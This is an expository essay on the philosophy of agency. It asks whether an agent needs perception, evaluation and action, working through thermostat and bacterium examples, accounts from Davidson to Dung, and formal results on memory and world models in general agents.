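# Does an Agent Need Perception, Evaluation and Action?

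## What is an agent, and what jobs do perception, evaluation and action do?

In philosophy, an agent is a thing with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether animals, companies, robots and computer programs also qualify. On many accounts, an agent perceives how things are, has some standard by which outcomes are better or worse, and acts on both. Whether an agent needs all three is an open question, and it is hardest to answer for evaluation. One can at least try to imagine something that perceives its surroundings and responds to them without counting anything as better or worse.

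In the loosest sense, anything that causes a change is acting, as acid does on metal. Agency is then virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts it. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates with the example of raising an arm. Someone who raises an arm to reach a book is acting, but if a muscle spasm or another person raises it, something is happening to them instead.

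The usual account of that difference, the standard conception of action, goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On their view, an action is something a person does intentionally, or does by doing something else intentionally. If a woman turns on a light on purpose and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him is also her action, because she did it by turning on the light. To act on purpose is to act for a reason, and in Davidson's early work a reason is a pair of mental states, here a desire for a lit room and a belief that the switch will light it.

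Davidson added that a movement is an intentional action when the desire and the belief cause it in the right way, and this causal theory became the standard one. The words "in the right way" are needed because the right mental states can cause the right movement without the person acting. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope, and the intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. Explaining what counts as "the right way" has been the theory's most persistent problem. Many philosophers of action now also think that intentions are states in their own right, which no combination of belief and desire can replace.

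Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude cats. Pacherie (2026) argues more generally in *Agency* that a theory which starts from human intentional action has trouble giving a positive account of anything simpler. The broader terms perception, evaluation and action leave open whether simpler systems are agents. A system's perceptual component is whatever makes its states, from a bare sensor signal to a belief, depend on its surroundings. Its evaluative component is whatever makes some outcomes count as better or worse for it in determining what it does, such as a desire, goal, preference or estimate of value. Its action component is whatever turns its states into effects on its surroundings.

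"Component" can mean a role (a job that gets done) or a part (a separate state or mechanism that does the job). Different parts can fill the same role. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example that a variety of devices can go into an engine's spark plug sockets without affecting how the engine runs. A role can also be filled without a separate part for it. A diesel engine needs no spark plugs, because the pistons squeeze the air until it is hot enough to light the fuel.

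### Direction of fit

Perceiving and evaluating can look alike, since a person can both believe that the window is open and want it to be open. Philosophers usually explain the difference with a story of Anscombe's from 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. Suppose both include eggs, but there are none in the basket. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list. The shopper's list isn't wrong, so he has to go back for the eggs. Beliefs, like the detective's list, have to match the world, whereas desires are like the shopping list, and the world has to change to match them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

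Turning the story into a definition has proved difficult. Michael Smith (1994) proposed that a belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the person perceives a wet road, whereas a desire for a dry road tends to survive that perception and to dispose the person to do something about it. Sobel and Copp (2001) object in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that an experienced driver who sees shimmering puddles on hot tarmac still believes the road is dry, because she knows the puddles are an illusion. The perception removes her belief only if she takes it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is already a belief, which is what Smith set out to define. Some desires don't fit his account either. A fair-weather fan wants the team to win, but that desire disappears once the team starts losing.

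Other philosophers distinguish belief from desire by saying that a person should hold a belief only if it is true, but may properly desire what is not yet the case. Sobel and Copp object that this account relies on the difference between being true and being satisfied, which is what it was supposed to explain.

Their objections are good reasons not to define two mental states by direction of fit, but they are weaker against using it as a rough test to distinguish two jobs. The test is whether, when a system's state and the world disagree, the system revises the state or acts on the world.

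### Two thermostats

Two thermostats each keep a room at 20 degrees. One is electronic and stores the number 20. When its sensor reads 18, it subtracts 18 from 20 and turns the heat on because the result is positive. At 21 degrees the result is −1, so it turns the heat off. The other thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools. Just below 20 degrees, the strip touches a metal contact, which closes the circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The maker fixed the contact's position at the factory. Someone who watched only the room and the heater could not tell which thermostat was in use.

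Perception and action are easy to find in both devices, but evaluation is harder. The electronic device's reading and the other's bend serve as perception, and each device's switch serves as action.

In the electronic thermostat, the stored 20 is the obvious candidate for evaluation, and it passes the shopping-list test. When the 20 and the 18 differ, the device heats the room, which changes the 18 to 19 and leaves the 20 as it was. In the 1930s, the physiologist Walter Cannon described the body's self-regulation in the same form, as a process that starts when an incoming signal differs from a fixed internal reference value. But the number alone is not a target, and any evaluation there is lies in the number together with the rule that uses it. If the rule were reversed, so that a positive result turned the heat off and a negative one turned it on, the device would keep driving a warm room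 further from the same stored 20.

The strip thermostat stores no number. One could conclude that it has no evaluation, since the metal only bends and closes a circuit. One could also find the evaluation in the position of the contact, which determines the temperature at which the heat comes on, just as a stored number would. The gap between strip and contact even widens as the room gets warmer, which is a little like a subtraction. Or one could say that the evaluation happened at the factory, where someone preferred rooms at 20 degrees and placed the contact accordingly.

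Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about thermostats for decades, usually without specifying which kind they meant. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) defended, partly as a provocation, the view that a thermostat has beliefs. In his simplest version, it has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He also considered a version with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and wrote that it was "not clear which is better". He tied neither version to a mechanism, though the second sounds like a description of the electronic device. He saw it as a benefit that the same description can apply to thermostats that measure and represent temperature in different ways, and on his approach both devices have the same goal.

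Dennett reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, "going along with the gag". He adds that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about heat.

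Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this is too generous. He argues that we can say an animal wants food because it gets food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and only the idea of getting food unites these episodes. A thermostat has no such variety to unite. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he explains that a single mechanism accounts for everything it does that looks goal-directed. If Bennett is right, neither thermostat wants anything, even the one with a stored number. But his condition applies to wants, and something could have an evaluative component in the wider sense without meeting it.

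### What evaluation is not

Several other things go by names like "goal" and "value", and the thermostats help to keep them apart.

A designer's purpose is a fact about the designer. The thermostat with the reversed rule is still meant to keep the room at 20 degrees, but nothing in it now favours 20. But according to Bennett, Dennett thinks a machine has "desires" only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal has them only because of what evolution selected its features for. Bennett answers that people attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks the attribution depends on how the animal behaves, or would behave, across different environments, however it came to be that way.

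A biological norm is a standard that a living thing or one of its organs can meet or fail to meet. A weak heart is failing at its job, even though nothing in the heart ranks strong pumping above weak. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account of "minimal agency" appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that bacteria have the goal of continuing to exist but do not mentally represent it. An observer can use such a norm to judge whether things are going well for the bacterium. An evaluative component must, by definition, also help determine what the bacterium does, and whether the norm does this is a further question. Neither thermostat has a norm of this kind, since neither keeps itself in existence.

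In machine learning, a reward is a number given to a system during training to score what happened. Suppose an engineer found the right place for the thermostat's contact by trial and error, scoring each position by how close the room stayed to 20 degrees. The scores shaped the thermostat, but they are recorded in the engineer's notebook, not in the device. Training can also leave values in the system itself. In model-free decision-making, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, a learner attaches values to actions based on past rewards and looks up those values when it has to choose. It then evaluates actions using the stored values, not the rewards themselves. Training can also leave a direct link from a stimulus to a response, with no value attached. People call both results habits, which obscures whether the learner has stored values.

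Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, as in pleasure and pain. Some philosophers define desire in terms of valence, so that to want tea is to be disposed to enjoy having it and to dislike going without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting tea is a disposition to do whatever one believes will get tea, and the feelings commonly accompany it. Rats without the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which drives much of their learning, can apparently still enjoy tastes. This suggests that pleasure and reward-based learning can occur separately, but it does not settle whether a creature that felt nothing could evaluate.

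### Three senses of "required"

The claim that an agent needs evaluation can mean that something has to fill the role of evaluation. If an agent lacked evaluation in this sense, nothing anywhere in its make-up would help determine what it did by making one outcome count as better than another.

It can also mean that a separate part has to fill the role. The electronic thermostat has such a part, a stored number that can be changed from 20 to 22 without affecting how the sensor and the switch work. In the strip thermostat, the metal that registers the temperature also closes the circuit, and it does so at 20 degrees because of how the maker shaped and placed the pieces. Someone who requires only the role can accept both devices, but someone who requires a separate part will probably accept only the electronic one, unless the position of a contact counts as a part. People can reasonably disagree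 about whether it does.

Or it can mean that the system must do the evaluating now, so that earlier evaluation by evolution, training or a designer is not enough. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, and Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with his own thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. The structuring cause is that somebody once wired the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske makes the same point about a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the reason it has that effect. The factory's preference for 20 degrees is among the structuring causes of what the strip thermostat does. The dispute is over whether such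 a preference can count as the thermostat's own evaluation.

The same problem comes up with animals. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee in which registering nectar triggers flight directly, with no desire in between. If evolution built that link because it fed earlier bees, the bee resembles the strip thermostat. O'Brien would not count it as an intentional agent, partly because it would keep flying at an impassable barrier, whereas a bee whose desire could subside might give up. She allows that a creature's biology or its designer can supply desire-like states, although she thinks an intentional agent needs some independence from them. So a standard can come from outside and still be present in the system, like the setting of 20 that somebody gave the electronic thermostat.

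Ludwig describes the opposite case, a person who came into existence exactly five minutes ago. We would still explain her actions by her reasons, although she has no past in which she could have acquired them. Ludwig offers this intuition, without resting his case on it, against Dretske, who holds that reasons depend on a history of learning. If the intuition is sound, present evaluation needs no history, but past evaluation might still make up for a lack of present evaluation.

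The answers to the three questions can differ. Someone could hold that every agent must evaluate, and must do so while it is running, but doesn't need a separate part for it. Someone could also hold that the evaluation done at the factory was enough. An answer about evaluation doesn't necessarily apply to perception or action. A heater on a timer has no sensor, but if its owner set the timer after noticing that the room gets cold at six, the owner did the perceiving earlier.

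## Which definitions of agency ask for all three?

Some philosophical definitions of agency require perception, evaluation and action together. Others leave out evaluation, or replace desire with something even a bacterium could have. The definitions rarely specify whether each requirement is for a role, a separate part, or something the system does at the time.

### Belief, desire and action

Davidson's causal theory requires all three. He held that an action is caused by two mental states: a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The pro attitude is the evaluative component, and the belief belongs to the perceptual one. The standard theory of agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, extends this account from actions to agents. It defines an agent as a being organised so that mental states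 of this kind would cause the right movements in the right way.

Davidson's term "pro attitude" covers wants, urges, moral views, social conventions and passing whims. Having one doesn't require judging that the action is worth doing. In his example, a man could have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted a definition that could also apply to groups. In their 2011 account, an agent has representational states that depict how things are, motivational states that specify how things are to be, and a capacity to act when the world does not match the motivational states. Their example of a simple agent is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. Davidson thought beliefs and desires required language, which the robot lacks.

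List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies much the same definition to AI. An intentional agent can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents what things are like. A desire represents a target state, ranks possible states, or assigns them utilities (numbers for how good they are). Since representing a target is enough, the 20 stored in the electronic thermostat might qualify as a desire.

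List also argues that explaining an action by beliefs and desires involves certain assumptions. Explaining a vote this way, for example, assumes that the voter could choose between parties, evaluated them in the light of her goals, and chose on that basis. The evaluation can be anything from slow deliberation to an instinctive reaction. If List is right, this kind of explanation needs evaluation, because nothing else in it explains why she chose one option over another.

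The three-part definition is still in use. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the ethicist Dominic Martin presented it at a symposium in May 2026 and added that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume. AI safety researchers divide agency in similar ways. LawZero, which develops AI without goals of its own, lists goals, intelligence and means of acting. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas list goals, situational awareness, planning and the capacity to carry out plans.

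### Real states or useful descriptions

Dennett's definition also mentions belief and desire, but he requires only that attributing them helps predict behavior. He defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by treating it as a rational agent. This is an interpretationist view of agency, on which being an agent consists in being interpretable as one.

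Realists hold that the system must have internal states with the right content, and most defenders of the standard theory are realists. List keeps Dennett's test but treats it as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence for gravity.

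The two readings can give different results for systems that behave alike but work differently. An interpretationist has to treat the strip thermostat and the electronic one the same way, whereas a realist can accept the electronic one because it stores a number and reject the other.

People who accept the same three-part definition can also disagree about whether a particular machine meets it. According to Facal, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told the symposium that current large language models are not agents, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. List thinks there is a good case for attributing beliefs and desires to many AI systems, and so for calling them agents. He concedes that a language model may answer inconsistently when a user rewords the prompt, which is evidence against stable beliefs, but he cites an argument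 by Levinstein and Herrmann that a model trained to predict text might acquire beliefs because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. They call it "largely an empirical matter" whether this has happened. A new definition of agency would not settle this dispute, because it is about whether the models have states such as beliefs and desires.

Realists also have to decide which internal states count. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that an explanation in terms of drives, which need not represent anything, is sometimes as good as one in terms of desires and can replace it. A hunger drive is still an evaluative component in the broad sense, since it gives getting food more weight than not getting it in determining what the animal does.

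### Definitions without evaluation

The best-known artificial intelligence textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a far more inclusive definition. The 1995 edition, quoted in *Defining Agency* by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, defines an agent as anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". Evaluation comes in only when Russell and Norvig define a rational agent, which does as well as it can by some performance measure, and that measure can be the designer's rather than the agent's own. They meant "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

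In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an artificial agent needs interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe interactivity as affecting and being affected by the environment, which covers perception and action. Autonomy is working without direct outside control, and adaptability is learning from past interactions. Wissuchek and Zschech point out that this definition omits goals, although people usually design artificial systems to fulfil objectives, and they add guidance by goals as a fourth condition.

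Adaptability, as Floridi and Sanders define it, does not require evaluation. It requires only that interactions can change the rules by which the system changes state. A river that cuts a new channel during one rainfall responds differently to the next, though neither channel is better for the river. Adaptability might require evaluation if it meant learning, because a system that learns arguably needs something that counts as doing better.

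Some newer proposals leave out evaluation because they make control the central idea. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) says the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if one took different actions. A machine that predicted the results of every move open to it, without ranking them, would seem to have this property.

The psychologist Liljeholm argues that theories of goal-directed behaviour are poor accounts of agency because they conflate how much actions affect outcomes with how rewarding the outcomes are. She proposes an index called instrumental divergence, which is roughly how much the outcomes of the available actions differ. Divergence is high if two buttons on a drinks machine dispense different drinks, and zero if both dispense drinks at random with the same probabilities, however good the drinks are.

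Such measures capture how much difference an agent could make, but they don't explain why it presses one button instead of the other. List's explanations need evaluation to account for that choice. Liljeholm suggests that divergence itself motivates choice, but then control is one of the things the agent values, so the explanation still involves evaluation.

### Something more basic than desire

Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most definitions use words like "perceive", "act" and "goal" without explaining them. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings and so helps to sustain itself. They base this definition on three conditions.

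One requirement is called individuality. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the boundary. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and a robot is usually a unit only because its parts hold together and its designer judges how the whole performs. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

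Another condition is interactional asymmetry, which requires the agent to be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that this depends on where the energy comes from. When a bird glides, the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding seems to be something the bird does.

The remaining condition, normativity, takes the place of desire. For the simplest agents, the norm is to stay in existence. A bacterium has to regulate what it does by that norm, and it is not enough that an observer could judge it by the norm. The agent must therefore still evaluate, but it doesn't need a separate part to do so.

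In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) also finds agency below the level of belief and desire. He defines primitive agency as coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that serves the organism's functions, as when a paramecium swims by beating its cilia. Digestion also serves the organism, but it doesn't count because a subsystem does it. Burge doesn't require perception for primitive agency, because he distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Origins of Objectivity*, his book on perception, quotes him as granting that an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human vision lie on a physiological continuum, but he holds that psychology has discovered a real boundary between them. If perception is understood in the broad sense, the amoeba's sensitivity already counts as a perceptual component.

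Fulda likewise places bacteria between automata and thinkers. They are too adaptive to be automata, but they can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers can. Their agency is a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that the causal theory defines action by what came before a movement. On his account, a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it happens. A spider that walks across the floor is acting, but if a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern, it is not. We can see the difference without crediting the spider with reasons. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver who coasts downhill, content with his speed and direction, is guiding the car because he is ready to intervene.

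Frankfurt doesn't name an evaluative component, but guidance seems to need one. A driver who would never correct the car's course, wherever it went, would not be guiding it. The standard for correcting it could be very simple, such as a direction to keep to.

Several defenders of the causal theory, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, reply that it can also explain guidance. Later philosophers developed Frankfurt's idea to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions without psychological causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that those versions are problematic and that Anscombe's approach handles such actions better.

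These proposals reverse the usual order, which starts with intentional human action and treats everything simpler as a reduced form of it. Pacherie presents the classical approach and its limits, then asks which minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to be genuine agency, and only then turns to conscious and joint agency.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system along five dimensions rather than classifying it as an agent or a non-agent. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without being prompted), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can score high on some and low on others, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. A pocket calculator has no goals in Dung's sense, because there is no state that it seeks out or maintains.

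### Four cases

| Account | Perceptual component | Evaluative component | Action component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Belief | Pro attitude | Movement caused by both |
| List and Pettit | Representational state | Motivational state | Capacity to act on both |
| Dennett | Belief, if attributing it predicts well | Desire, on the same condition | Behaviour to be predicted |
| Russell and Norvig | Sensors | Not required | Effectors |
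| Floridi and Sanders | Being affected by the environment | Not required | Affecting the environment |
| Davoody Beni | Model of what actions would lead to | Not mentioned | Actions to be modelled |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Implied by adaptive regulation | Norm, at its simplest to stay in existence | Regulating exchanges with the environment |
| Burge | Sensitivity is enough | Functions of the whole organism | Coordinated behaviour of the whole |
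| Frankfurt | Implied by guidance | Implied by guidance | Guided movement |
| Dung | Beliefs, for intentionality only | Goal-directedness, by degrees | Efficacy, by degrees |

Russell and Norvig count a thermostat as an agent because it has a sensor and a switch. Davidson would not, because he would deny that it has beliefs. It fails Floridi and Sanders's test because it never changes its own rule. For List and Pettit, the answer depends on whether its reading and its setting count as representations. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude it because keeping a room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence.

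A *bacterium* that swims towards food is an agent according to Barandiaran and colleagues, Burge and Fulda, whose accounts start from biology. Dung credits it with a minimal degree of goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but no planning or intentionality. Davidson would not count it or the thermostat as an agent.

A company has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, targets that its board has adopted, and employees who carry out its decisions. List and Pettit count such a group as an agent if its attitudes are consistent with one another. Suppose a board of three agrees to expand the business if, and only if, demand is rising and costs are under control. One director believes both, another believes only that demand is rising, and the last believes only that costs are under control. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority also votes against expanding, so the board's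 views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The group needs some procedure for resolving such conflicts before it can act on a single view.

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, treats consistency as a general condition of agency. He argues that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this.

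Some definitions classify agents and others classify actions, as the *sleepwalker* shows. A sleeping person still has the capacity to act, so on most accounts she remains an agent. Davidson and Frankfurt would ask whether her walk is an action. If she steers around the furniture, something is guiding her movements, but it is unclear whether she is the one guiding them. Barandiaran and colleagues have a similar worry about behaviour triggered by an isolated internal mechanism, because they require the agent as a whole to drive itself. List says that a sleepwalker does not meet his conditions for free will, which are intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and control of one's actions by one's intentional states, but he does not specify which is missing.

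### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such questions have no answer until someone makes four choices. They divide the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Applying these conditions requires choosing where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary.

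The argument about goals bears most directly on evaluation. One can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, and a thermostat stuck at 20 the goal of outputting 20. Abel and colleagues also cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no choice is a mistake when all outcomes are equally good. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to say which goal a system has.

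This doesn't make every choice of frame equally good. If an experimenter opens a window on a cold day, the working thermostat will turn on the heat, while the broken one will carry on as before. The zero reward is consistent with the result of this experiment and every other, but only because it rules nothing out. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, the rock's goal is useless because it adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

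Their argument about boundaries is also open to dispute. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person's stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. Barandiaran and colleagues required individuality so that observers would not have to make this choice. It may be arbitrary whether the stick belongs to the person, but a cell that maintains its own membrane is separate from the water around it regardless of any observer.

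### How much of the disagreement is about the word?

Facal reports that the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj attributed many disputes about AI agency to poor translation between philosophical and technical vocabularies. One way to check is to stop using the word "agent" and see what disagreement remains. Davidson would then have very little to dispute with Russell and Norvig about the thermostat, since all three could agree that it has a sensor and a switch but no beliefs.

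Much of the dispute over AI disappears in the same way. Barandiaran told the same symposium that current AI may have intelligence without agency, because it lacks the self-maintaining organisation of living things. List doesn't claim that AI systems maintain themselves, so both can be right about different kinds of agency. The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds reflection on them. He advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

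The remaining disagreement is about which systems we can explain in the same way. If goals explain an organism's behaviour only because pursuing the wrong ones would end its existence, then talk of a chess program's goals is shorthand for what its makers wanted, and that talk should become unreliable in situations they never considered. If List is right, a goal state can explain what a machine does in the way a desire explains what a person does. Changing that state should then change the machine's behaviour across many situations, including unfamiliar ones, just as a traveller who changes her destination takes different turns along the way.

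Davoody Beni also makes a claim of this sort, holding that the ability to model outcomes is "super-explanatory", meaning that it accounts for the other features agents share. That claim would be wrong if systems with this ability had little else in common, however people used the word "agent".

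## Can an agent do without perception or a model of the world?

There are weaker and stronger versions of the requirement that an agent perceive. The weakest requires only input, meaning that the surroundings must affect the system while it runs, as cold air bends the metal in the strip thermostat. A stronger version requires a representation, a state inside the system that stands for how things are outside and can persist when the sensors no longer register them. Someone at work who remembers that she left the oven on has a state like this. The strongest version requires a world model, which predicts what each available action would lead to. A driver uses one when she keeps her foot off the brake because she expects that braking on ice would make the car skid.

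### A blind machine and a sheltered bacterium

Suppose a factory machine with no sensors repeatedly lowers a drill, raises it and advances a conveyor belt. As long as the workpieces arrive on time, it drills each one in the right place. If the belt is empty, it makes the same movements anyway. The machine affects its surroundings, but it fails most definitions of agency. Russell and Norvig require an agent to have sensors, and Frankfurt requires it to guide its movements, whereas this machine would never correct a drill that went off course. The engineer who matched the sequence to the belt did the perceiving beforehand, like the owner who set the heater's timer.

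The requirement for input is best understood as a requirement that an agent would respond if its surroundings changed. A person who recites a poem to herself in a dark, silent room receives almost no input, yet she is still acting. She would stop if she smelled smoke, whereas only a power cut or a breakdown could stop the drill.

A system whose surroundings never change is a less clear case. A species of bacterium might, for example, have lived for millions of generations in water with a constant temperature, acidity and food supply. Building sensors takes energy, and here they would always give the same reading, so evolution would probably have removed them. The bacterium would still repair its membrane, take in food and divide.

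Unlike the drill, the bacterium adjusts what it does, since it repairs its membrane only when there is damage. But the damage is part of the bacterium, not its surroundings. Whether the bacterium has a perceptual component depends on how broadly one defines the term. Its energy level depends on the food in the water and would fall if the food ran short. On the broadest definition, this dependence counts as perception, even though the bacterium never uses it. Someone who requires a dedicated sensor would say that the bacterium perceives nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues could still count it as an agent if it regulates its exchanges with the water, for example by letting in more food when its energy is low.

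Input therefore seems to matter because an agent has to respond to whatever might go wrong, and for almost every real organism that includes things outside it. The imaginary bacterium can do without sensors only because nothing outside it ever goes wrong.

### Intelligence without representation

The drill and the bacterium test only whether an agent needs input. Many AI researchers used to assume that a robot also needed an objective model of its surroundings that identified each object and tracked it over time. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this assumption. He built his robots from simple systems that ran in parallel, rather than from modules that passed descriptions of the world to one another. Each system had its own connection to the world through sensing and movement.

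In a robot like this, one system might turn the wheels away from anything close by, while another makes the robot wander. No part of the robot needs a map of the office, so if someone moves a chair, it has no record to update. Its sensors will register the chair in its new place. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He reported that a series of such robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

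Critics took him to be rejecting representation altogether. He called that criticism invalid in a reply quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. He had rejected the traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed a robot to have "partial models of the world". His robots also depended more on input than traditional ones did, because they had no stored map. They resembled the strip thermostat in how they handled evaluation, since a robot can turn away from walls without containing any state that represents collisions as bad.

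The world can serve as its own model only when an agent can currently perceive what it needs to know. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to do well in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot in the lobby can't tell from its camera which way to turn, so it has to remember something from earlier, such as the street it came in from.

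Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds for any design. If every good policy passes through the lobby, and no action there is good in both buildings, then the agent's memory must differ between the buildings. They also bound how small the difference can be. Suppose a wrong turn loses 1 point, delay loses almost nothing, and the robot's average score in each building is at most 0.1 below the best possible. Then someone who read only its memory in the lobby could identify the building at least about 90 per cent of the time. If the stairs straight ahead were as good as the lift in both buildings, the robot could ignore which building it was in.

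This is an argument for representation, but it doesn't require a world model. A robot could remember which street it came from and turn left on that basis, without predicting anything. To recover the effects of actions from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to estimate the values of a suitable set of test goals.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

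Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use "world model" for very different things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term for something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, whatever the agent's design.

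Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, but no rewards. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent reached the current state. They also assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

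The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of such goals has a depth *n*, the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also allow a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It observes the full state and never acts at random. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. This bound must hold for every goal of depth *n* or less.

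Given only such a policy, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, has an error of at most 0.1 at depth 501. So even an agent that usually fails at long goals must have an accurate model.

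Rare events are an exception. With δ = 0.1 and depth 501, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.002. Because the error can be twice the probability, the agent need not know whether the event can happen at all.

### How to get the model out

The proof is a procedure for querying the policy. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.5. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most *k* of its next 25 pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open on more than *k* of them. The goal has a depth of 51, because each of the 25 pushes takes two sub-goals (push the door, get the right result) and the button adds one.

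Red is almost certain to succeed when *k* is 0, and green is certain to succeed when *k* is 25. The experimenter raises *k* step by step and records when the robot switches from red to green. At *k* = 11, red succeeds with probability 0.655 and green with 0.345, so a robot with δ = 0.1 has to press red. At *k* = 13 the probabilities are reversed, so it has to press green. At *k* = 12 they are equal, so the robot first presses green at either 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, which is much closer to the true 0.5 than the theorem guarantees. The experimenter only needs to see the first button press and can stop watching before the robot pushes the door.

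Repeating this for every transition yields the whole model and requires only the goals and the policy's responses to them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goals from a policy and a model.

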